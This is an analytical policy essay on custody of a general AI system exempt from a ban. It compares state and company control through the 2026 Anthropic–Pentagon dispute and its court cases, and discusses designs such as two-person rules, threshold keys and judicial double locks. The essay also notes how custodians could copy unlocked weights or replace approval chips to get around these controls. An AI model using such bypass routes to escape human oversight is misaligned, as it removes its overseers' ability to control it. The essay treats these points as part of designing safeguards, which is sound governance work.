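| Motive | Staying in office, carrying out policies, security | Profit, growth, the founders' own aims |
| Ability to refuse a customer | Low, because agencies answer to the head of government | Higher, but refusing costs money and may bring retaliation |

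For a domestic opponent, the custodian's power to coerce matters most. An incumbent can turn what a general AI finds into an audit, a prosecution or an arrest. A company that found a mistake in a donor's tax return could only report it, publish it or threaten to. It could also hack the donor's email, but that is a crime, and the company would not control the police who investigated it.

Elections look like a better check than shareholder votes, but they are weaker against this abuse than against most others. An incumbent who uses AI against rival candidates, journalists and donors is attacking the people who would organise his defeat. Company leaders can also be hard to remove. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after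 nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

The state also faces stricter legal limits. In the United States, constitutional rules on searches and free speech bind the government but generally not companies. The rules are stricter because governments can do more harm, so they are not by themselves evidence that the government is safer.

### The case for the state

The most developed argument for a public custodian is *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, who worked at the White House for seven years. They use "public AI" to mean publicly owned AI together with strict regulation of private AI. The government would run its own data centres, train its own models and hire its own engineers. It would regulate AI companies much as it once regulated railways, which could not own the coal companies whose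 coal they carried.

This plan would allow private AI to continue, so it does not involve a ban that exempts the government. But most of its reasons for trusting a public custodian would also apply to a government system exempt from a ban.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public AI would be more accountable than private AI, because Congress, the courts and the press can oversee the government. They also warn that a private owner can override an elected government, citing Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces. They ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a major conflict, whatever one thinks of the war. A government that depends on a few AI companies gives their owners similar power.

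Companies also have to make money, which Sitaraman and Pascal expect will push them to release powerful AI without enough testing, and perhaps to do what authoritarian governments ask in return for access to their markets. The American government, by contrast, has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets. If an AI turned out to be extremely dangerous, Sitaraman and Pascal would prefer that public employees encounter it first, in a closed, classified facility.

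There is some historical basis for fearing companies that have the powers of a state. The East India Company collected taxes in Bengal from 1765 and built an army larger than Britain's own. The people it taxed had no vote in how it was run, unlike its shareholders in London. Companies today cannot arrest anyone, but that depends on the state remaining stronger than they are. If one company alone held general AI, the state might not stay stronger for long.

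Voters can also elect people to change a law that allows a use of AI they dislike, but they have no such power over a chief executive's list of forbidden uses. Someone who applauds one company's refusal may be dismayed when another refuses to help investigate its owner's friends.

These arguments are good for foreign policy and accidents, where the incumbent and the public mostly want the same thing, but much weaker when the incumbent is the danger. Sitaraman and Pascal say in a footnote that accountability would probably work through political appointees who manage risks to the president, as well as through Congress and the press. Appointees might warn a president that spying on his rivals would cause a scandal, but they work for him. Congress and the press would struggle to find out what happens inside a classified facility.

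Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI. Their case for a public custodian therefore depends on how well those safeguards work.

### The case for companies

If a company holds the AI, an incumbent who wants to use it against his opponents has to get the company's help or deceive it, and the company cannot prosecute anyone without the state. The abuse then takes two organisations with different interests, and either may expose the other. If the state holds the AI, it can carry out the abuse without another organisation.

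A company that runs a model on its own computers can also see how its customers use it. That is how Anthropic caught the Malian and Chinese users described earlier. If a state ran its own model, only its own staff could see how it was used.

Customers can also leave a company, whereas nobody can switch to a different tax office. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that after OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

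Competition offers less protection than it first appears to. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that only a few companies in the world can afford the computing power that AI needs, and that the chipmakers have almost no rivals. Competition can also help a government that wants something objectionable, because a company that refuses may lose the contract to one that agrees. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much protection a company's refusal provides.

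### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's account of what the two sides did not dispute, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 its users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control.

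In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a contract term that lets a government customer use an AI model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the same term into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it told the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

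The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. If so, a contract forbidding it would not seem to rule out anything the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon may have refused such a contract on principle. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, later said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that call in the middle of an operation.

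Another explanation is that the two sides meant different things by mass surveillance. Agencies consider it lawful to buy Americans' data in bulk, and analysing that data was the use Anthropic had objected to. According to Bang and Gallagher, Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that where this kind of AI surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, then asked Anthropic and three rivals whether they forbid government customers to analyse purchased data. Both explanations are probably partly right. Parnell's statement offers little reassurance to people who think that analysing bought data about millions of people is mass surveillance.

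Anthropic could not enforce either restriction. According to Lin's order, once Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The Pentagon and its contractors were therefore already the model's custodians. Anthropic's only leverage was newer models that the Pentagon might want and a contract, and it could not check whether the contract was being followed.

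### The designation and the courts

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

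Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even work unrelated to the armed forces. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a military procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

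Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Lin suspended the one under the procurement statute in March and struck it down on 27 August, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also said the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

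The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority read the 2018 law as requiring only a reasonable belief that a product is risky, whether or not its supplier is hostile, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during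 an operation. The judges also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

Lin examined what seem to be the same two incidents and found them much less significant. In one, the researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a military software supplier, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court had reason to defer to the Pentagon during a war, but Lin's account of the evidence is more detailed and, on these two incidents, more convincing.

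Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also requires malice. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, warning that no company could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

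On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample.

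In late November, the Pentagon was still free to keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk, and complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in Lin's account.

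The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for the idea of AI that refuses illegal orders. If a government may exclude a model because it might refuse to cooperate, developers selling to that government have a reason to offer models that refuse less. The ruling does not concern plainly illegal orders, so a later court could still treat those differently.

### What the rival companies accepted

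Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reports that Musk's company xAI accepted all lawful uses, and that Michael said in February that OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei, who had just lost the work to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

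OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. After public criticism, OpenAI said in March that it had added a term in which the Pentagon agreed not to use them intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The wording is close to what Anthropic had asked for. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for something else, and OpenAI can enforce the term only if it can find out about a breach.

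Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Google's exact terms are less clear, but it probably accepted some version of the term on lawful use, because Hegseth had ordered that term into every AI contract.

### What the refusal achieved

Refusing did not ruin Anthropic. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or less than 1% a year of the $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported in February. By May that figure had passed $47 billion. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

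But the potential losses were much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if military contractors had to drop it, and says the exclusion has already cost it billions in missed business. No court has confirmed that estimate. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

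The refusal also did not keep general-purpose AI from the Pentagon. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Other suppliers were also available, as Hegseth had told Anthropic in February.

A government that can choose among suppliers needs only one of them to agree. Suppose there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the government finds a willing supplier 59% of the time. With eight suppliers, that rises to 83%. Anthropic was in a much weaker position than an official like Walters, who can block an order because the president has only one tax agency.

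Still, the refusal made a private negotiation public, and the reaction probably helped to produce OpenAI's added promise. It also led to a lawsuit that revealed the Pentagon's emails and its four-page justification. Little of this would happen if the state built the system itself. An agency head who objected could be overruled or dismissed, and would have less freedom to complain, because the Supreme Court lets the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's. Lin held that this weaker protection did not apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract.

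A state that has built its own exempt system needs no supplier's consent to use it, though it may need private help to build it. Sitaraman and Pascal describe a Pentagon platform for developing AI that a contractor built and operated on a private cloud. They also found that a national programme to give researchers computing power relied on contributions from AI companies. A contractor's engineers might refuse or leak. But a chip maker does not know how its chips will be used, and a contractor that has handed over a finished model is in the same position Anthropic was in.

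The arguments slightly favour companies over the state as custodians when the concern is use against domestic opponents. A company can publicly refuse to help and survive, which an agency under the president's command usually cannot. This advantage is larger if the company keeps the model on its own computers, where it can see and stop misuse, and nearly disappears once the company hands the model over.

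### Companies that help governments watch people

Companies often have no wish to refuse government requests. Telegraph companies gave Americans' messages to the NSA for decades, and data brokers sell data to the police today. Even Anthropic reportedly agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified intercepts. If a company profits from helping the incumbent, involving it as well as the state adds little protection.

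Boguslaw (2026) reports in the American Prospect article *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The change would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that it would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI.

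That last claim is weakly supported. The one published proposal that Boguslaw discusses is a 20-page report from August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It argues that AI should count as critical infrastructure because nearly every other kind now relies on it. That is reasonable, especially since AI-driven security patches reportedly caused recent failures in banking and aviation software. Companies and the police also have good reasons to share information about people who plan to attack a data centre.

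The proposal is still a reason for caution. Most protesters against data centres oppose a company lawfully, and many also oppose the government that supports it. If the company can report them to the FBI and the FBI can ask the company for more information, both have an interest in watching the same people. Any law that widened such sharing could limit it to evidence of crimes and exclude lawful protest.

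A company close to the incumbent could be harder to hold to account than a state agency. Some constitutional limits would not apply to what it did on its own initiative, and freedom of information laws would not cover its files. Courts can treat a company as part of the government when officials direct it, but an opponent would first have to prove that they did. The case for companies as custodians therefore depends on their independence from the government, which may be their largest customer.

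### No custodian, several custodians or an independent body

One answer is that nobody should hold general AI, which seems to be what Sanders and Casar want. This is safer for domestic opponents than custody by either a state or a company, because an incumbent government would have no such system to use against them. The usual objection is that a foreign rival might build one anyway, but rivalry justifies using general AI only against foreign powers. A ban would still leave in place the weaker software that Moscow's police used to find protesters.

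Another possibility is several rival custodians. Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to exist alongside competing private systems, so that the government does not depend on any one company. Opponents could then rent a system comparable to the government's, which would restore much of the balance that an exemption removes.

Having several custodians creates more places where thieves could steal a system or staff could lose control of it. People who want a ban because they fear losing control of AI will not accept half a dozen custodians as a remedy. Rival custodians might not stay independent of the government, either. The administration made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and it could use the same power against every American company at once. Having several custodians protects opponents well only if the incumbent cannot shut down or intimidate them all.

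A legislature could also give the system to a public body outside the executive's command, with its own budget and leaders who serve long fixed terms. Such a body would not have to win elections or satisfy shareholders. Central banks show that elected governments can tolerate this kind of independence even when the decisions hurt them. The body would accept requests from ministries but refuse any that targeted lawful opponents.

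In the United States, the president's power to dismiss officials is a serious obstacle to giving custody to an independent body. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, although it suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case. Congress could place the body under its own control instead, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. A congressional body could perhaps keep the system and record who used it, but probably could not run it for the police or the army.

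An independent body would also not be under democratic control. Its leaders could favour one party, and voters would find them harder to remove than a president. Splitting appointments between the government and the opposition would reduce this risk but would occasionally cause deadlock. The body would also need its own engineers and guards, because an incumbent who commands the only soldiers at the data centre can take the system even if the law forbids it.

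## Two-person rules and approval by several parties

A state that keeps control of an exempt system can still stop any one person from using it alone. Governments have the most experience of this with nuclear weapons, where a single technician or officer could otherwise cause a catastrophe. The two-person rule used for those weapons would also prevent some abuses of general AI, but governments designed it to guard against disobedient subordinates rather than a president.

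### The nuclear two-person rule

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units that handle nuclear weapons to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must have passed a reliability check, know the safety rules for the task, and be able to recognise a wrong act promptly. If one starts to do something unauthorised, the other must step in immediately. The unit must report a violation whenever someone alone in the zone could have tampered with a weapon, even if they didn't.

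Other rules keep the second person from being a formality. A guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside, and two people with only interim certification cannot form a pair. Seals show whether anyone has touched a switch or cover, and people who store some types of seal cannot also install them.

Launching a Minuteman missile works on the same principle. Two officers on duty in a control centre separately decode any order that arrives. Each knows the combination to only one of the two padlocks on a safe. They open it together and compare the order with the codes inside. If the codes match, they enter an unlocking code from the order and turn two keys together. One person could not reach both keys in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. A crew in another control centre normally has to do the same before a missile leaves its silo.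 US Air Force doctrine also describes permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters an authorised code.

A two-person rule for an exempt system would stop some of the kinds of abuse documented in the United States. The FBI analyst who searched for 19,000 campaign donors at once would have needed a colleague's approval, and the colleague might have asked what the donors were suspected of. The rule would also stop an employee from looking up a former partner.

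A two-person rule would work less well on a system that acts for long periods by itself. The Air Force rule depends on the second person recognising a wrong act, which is possible when a technician reaches for the wrong switch. A general AI might spend three weeks on a one-sentence instruction and take thousands of steps that neither person watches. Another copy of the AI could check those steps, but it would probably share the first one's faults. People therefore have to apply the rule to a few decisions they can understand, such as which data the system may read.

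### An order from the president

The two officers in the control centre check that an order is genuine but do not decide whether it is wise. A Department of Defense instruction calls the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this policy to a 1948 National Security Council decision.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress, describes how the president would give the order. If sensors detected an attack, the president would hold an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. They would explain the options, some of which are in a book of war plans that an aide carries. The president would choose one, prove his identity with codes from a card he keeps on him, and send the order to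 the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which would prepare the weapons.

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 that, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, so they could object to a strike that broke the laws of war. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. If the order is lawful, neither the officers nor Congress can overrule it.

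The nuclear two-person rule was meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that past reforms, and even the president's sole authority to order a launch, had the same aim. Only recent proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike by the president. A two-person rule alone therefore doesn't remove the main danger to domestic opponents, because if the incumbent lawfully orders a search of the opposition's donors, two obedient officials can carry it out as easily as one.

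The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval so that the country can respond quickly to an attack. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten to decide. No search of donors' tax returns is that urgent, so other people could take days to consider one without putting the country at risk.

### Threshold approval

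Under threshold approval, *n* people or bodies each hold a key, and at least *k* of them must agree before an action can go ahead. If a minister, a judge and an opposition politician each hold a key and any two are enough, the rule is two of three. ICANN, which manages the internet's address system, requires at least three of seven volunteers from different countries to take part before its staff can use the key that helps authenticate the whole system.

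The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret in this way. For a two-of-three rule, the designer treats the secret as a number and draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each holder gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line, so any two holders can find the number together. A single holder learns nothing about the number, because a line can be drawn from one point to any number on the axis. For a larger threshold of *k* holders, the designer uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

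A government could encrypt the weights of an exempt model and divide the key among the holders. But once the holders had unlocked the model, the staff running it could copy it and use the copy without asking them again. A better design would use chips that carry out a sensitive instruction only if enough holders have signed it. The custodian would still have the chips in its own building and could try to replace them. The keys can't stop a government that is willing to bypass them, but someone would have to do so deliberately, which is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

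Choosing *k* and *n* involves a trade-off. Suppose each holder independently has a 20% chance of approving an improper order and a 95% chance of approving a proper one. The other 5% covers illness, misunderstanding and excessive caution.

| Approvals needed | Improper order succeeds | Proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
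| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% |

Requiring every approver to agree gives the best protection against abuse, but it also blocks many proper orders. Blocking them would be intolerable in air defence, where a delay could kill people. It matters much less for a search of residents' records, since officials can usually correct their request and ask again.

### Which decisions need several keys

A legislature could require several parties to approve starting an exempt system, changing its instructions, or giving it data about people in the country. Approval to start the system is the least useful of the three. The government would ask for it rarely, probably citing a foreign threat, and the approvers would be under great pressure to agree. They would also learn little about what the system would do a year later.

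Changes to instructions, including any further training, need more protection because they could undo a model's refusals. Such changes are infrequent and affect everything the system does afterwards, so careful review would add little work per task. But a holder without technical training may not understand what a change does. An engineer could describe the removal of a safeguard as an improvement in reliability, perhaps sincerely.

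The requirement for approval by several parties is most needed when someone wants to give the system access to domestic data. An incumbent cannot use the system to find mistakes in donors' tax returns or trace who attends opposition meetings unless somebody gives it the returns or the location records. A judge or a legislator can also understand a request for such access without knowing how the model works. Refusing the request leaves foreign defence, the main reason for the exemption, largely unaffected.

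The Defense Intelligence Agency required several approvals before staff searched its database of Americans' locations, but all of them came from inside the agency. A rule on access to data also would not stop an incumbent from using public information to smear a well-known politician. The AI's initial specification should therefore forbid partisan work, and several bodies should have to approve changes to its instructions as well as access to data.

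### Who appoints the key holders

The figures in the table assume that the holders decide independently. If three of them would each approve an improper order with probability 0.2, all three approve it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there is also a 50% chance that all three are loyal appointees who approve whatever the incumbent wants, the order succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.008, or about 50%.

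Adding keys barely reduces the chance that every holder approves. If there is a 50% chance that the holders are all loyal, going from three holders to ten lowers the chance of approval only from 50.4% to just over 50%. With three holders, cutting the chance that they are all loyal to 10% lowers the chance of approval to about 11%. Appointing holders independently therefore matters more than adding keys.

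A single independent key holder can provide most of the protection if that holder's agreement is required. Suppose the incumbent appoints two of three holders, there is a 50% chance that both are loyal, and someone else chooses the third. If all three must agree, an improper order succeeds about 10% of the time. If any two are enough, a loyal pair can ignore the third, and the chance rises to about 55%. The number of approvals required therefore has to be higher than the number of holders the incumbent can influence.

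The probabilities are invented, but the conclusion depends on how the holders' loyalties are related, not on the exact numbers. People appointed by the same president may still disagree, as the Justice Department did with Bush in 2004, and people from rival institutions may share a fear after a terrorist attack.

### Britain's double lock

The United Kingdom requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance powers. Under this "double lock", a secretary of state and then a Judicial Commissioner must approve a warrant, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. The commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews whether the minister could reasonably conclude that the warrant was necessary and proportionate.

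The prime minister appoints the commissioners, but the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Lord Chancellor, who is a minister, and the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland to recommend each candidate jointly. Commissioners serve three years, and the prime minister generally cannot remove one early unless both Houses of Parliament vote for it. But because the terms are renewable, a commissioner who wants to stay has some reason to avoid annoying the government, so a single long term would be safer.

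The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that supports the commissioners, shows how often they refuse approval. The table covers the powers most relevant to domestic opponents.

| Type of request, 2024 | Considered | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of particular targets' communications | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
| Hacking of particular targets' devices | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
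| Large datasets about many people (class and specific warrants) | 159 | 158 | 1 |
| Phone or internet records to identify a journalist's source | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Across all their powers, the commissioners refused 13 of roughly 7,200 requests. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, and approved most of those requests after the applicant supplied it or revised the application.

A refusal rate this low could mean that the commissioners approve almost anything, or that officials prepare their requests carefully because they know a judge will read them, or drop the bad ones before a minister sees them. The number of refusals cannot show which is true. Thirteen refusals would imply about 16 improper requests in the year if commissioners caught 80% of them, but about 130 if they caught only 10%. The revised applications are better evidence that the judges read what they sign, but they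 do not show how a commissioner would treat a skilfully disguised political request.

A commissioner also depends on what the applicant discloses. MI5, the domestic security service, gave false evidence to the High Court and to a surveillance tribunal in litigation over an agent known as X. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry that found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. An agency that misleads a court could also mislead a commissioner, although those proceedings were not warrant applications. In Poland, judges approved surveillance without knowing that the agency requesting it would use Pegasus.

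General AI could make the judges' work harder by giving them more applications to review. A system that drafts a plausible application in seconds could produce tens of thousands a year, each with a well-written justification. IPCO says it has recently reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants the judges review, set IPCO's budget for 2025–26 at £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. A law that relied on such approvals could limit how many requests the government may submit, or at least protect the approvers' budget from the ministers they check.

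### The prime minister's key

Under part 2 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a secretary of state may not issue a warrant to intercept the communications of a member of Parliament without the prime minister's approval. The same rule covers members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the Act has a parallel rule for hacking their devices. A judge must still approve the warrant, so three people must agree to it instead of two.

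Since 2024 the prime minister has been able to name up to five secretaries of state as substitutes. One of them may approve an urgent warrant if the prime minister is incapacitated or cannot use secure communications. The substitute cannot be the minister asking for the warrant.

Requiring the prime minister's approval as well protects an opposition member less than it seems. The prime minister leads the governing party, has more to gain than anyone from reading the opposition's messages, and usually chose the secretary of state. The incumbent therefore controls two of the three approvals, and the judge's is the only independent one, as it is for an ordinary target.

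The rule prevents a home secretary from spying on a rival without telling the prime minister. It also makes responsibility clear. Kyriakos Mitsotakis could say he had not known about the wiretap on Nikos Androulakis, but a British prime minister who had personally approved such a warrant could not. The rule doesn't cover candidates who have not yet won a seat, party officials, donors or journalists, which leaves out most of the people an incumbent might want to watch during an election.

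### Germany's G10 Commission

Germany gives the second decision to the G10 Commission, whose members are chosen through parliament. Article 10 of the constitution protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls, but the G10 Act allows the intelligence services to intercept them. A ministry orders the interception, and the commission decides whether it is lawful and necessary. In an urgent case the ministry may begin first, but it must stop if the commission says no.

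The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, elects a panel of its members to oversee the intelligence services. That panel appoints the commission for the length of the parliamentary term, after hearing the government's view. Commissioners do not have to be members of parliament, but some must be qualified to serve as judges. The government cannot give commissioners instructions. They usually include people nominated by opposition parties, but the commission decides by majority, so an opposition nominee cannot block a warrant alone.

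Whether the German design protects the opposition better than the British one depends on who controls the appointments. British judges help to select the commissioners, so a change of government hardly affects who gives the second approval. In Germany, a candidate for the panel needs votes from a majority of the Bundestag's members, which the governing coalition normally has. In June 2025 the Bundestag rejected both candidates of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, and the candidate of the Left, a smaller opposition party.

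Members had a serious reason to reject the AfD's candidates, since the domestic intelligence service was monitoring the party for suspected extremism. A party under surveillance should probably not help choose the people who approve the surveillance. But the same rule would let a less scrupulous majority exclude a harmless opponent.

The commission has also been unable to force the government to share information. In 2015 it sued in the Constitutional Court for a list of search terms that the American NSA had given Germany's foreign intelligence service. The court dismissed the case in 2016 because the commission lacked standing. Anyone who holds a key to an exempt system would need a legal right to see the full request, and a right to sue if the government withheld part of it.

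### Forethought's proposals for government AI

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies similar ideas to the army, intelligence agencies and police, and recommends that legislatures write rules into law before those bodies depend on AI. For autonomous weapons, its ideas include approval by several parties, a limit on how much force one person can command, and geofencing, which prevents a weapon from working outside a set area. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs such weapons specifically, and the executive could withdraw it at any time.

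Forethought's earlier study of AI-enabled coups describes two ways to divide command. One keeps the existing hierarchy, with each officer controlling a few machines and a general able to direct a large group only through those officers. The other lets a large group of machines act together but requires several people to approve the orders given to it. Larger changes in objectives would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto. The first approach preserves a safeguard similar to the one that protected South Korea during its 2024 constitutional crisis, when several commanders refused to carry out orders.

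Both ideas could apply to data as well as weapons. A geofence for an exempt system would block its access to records about residents unless several bodies agreed to lift it. A limit on one official's power could cap the number of people he may investigate with the system each month. The limit might be more useful than the geofence against selective audits, where each case looks proper and a campaign is visible only in the number of cases.

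Forethought wants a plan ready in case a government sets up its own AI project. The plan would distribute power through a board representing several parties, outside audits and provisions that expire. Forethought expects such a project to follow a crisis, when officials will use whatever plan already exists, which is a sensible reason to design the safeguards early. It accepts that the safeguards could slow a government's adoption of AI, and favours those that reduce ability only slightly.

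The proposals are outlines, and they leave a significant gap by not specifying who would appoint the approvers. Forethought's coup study suggests approval by "multiple high-ranking officials", but a president may have chosen all of them and be able to dismiss them. Three such officials could offer little more protection than one. Most of the protection would then come from judicial vetoes, which the study mentions only as a possibility.

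### Giving a key to the opposition

The most direct way to protect the opposition is to require its consent. Forethought would give legislators from all the main parties access to some of an AI's abilities, but would not give the opposition a veto. Ohio's election boards offer a modest precedent for shared control. They keep ballots under two locks, with a Republican holding one key and a Democrat the other, so neither party can enter the room alone. Both parties also need the room opened on a known date.

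An exempt system is a harder case, because the opposition may not want anyone to use it at all. An opposition key holder who refused every request could demand concessions on unrelated matters, such as the budget. The law can reduce this problem by giving the opposition a key only for domestic data and for changes to the system's instructions. The army could then keep using the system against foreign targets during a dispute. A refusal would have to be in writing, and a panel of judges could review it within a few days. The judges should be able to overrule the opposition only where the government has shown evidence of a serious crime, because a broader power would make the opposition's refusal merely advisory.

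That review would also help when the suspect is the holder's own colleague. Suppose the police believe that an opposition politician is selling secrets to a foreign power. A party leader asked to approve a search might refuse out of loyalty or warn the suspect. In such cases a judge could take the leader's place, but the government would first have to convince the judge that the suspicion was justified. Otherwise, an incumbent could avoid the opposition's veto by accusing the opposition.

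In an emergency, British ministers can issue a warrant without a judge's approval, but a judge must review it within three working days. If the judge refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the judge can order officials to destroy what they have collected. Three days may be acceptable for tapping one telephone, but a general AI with access to a national database could identify thousands of opponents in that time, and the incumbent would remember the important names even after officials destroyed the files. An emergency power to use an exempt system should therefore last only a few hours, cover only named people, and give no access to the rest of the database.

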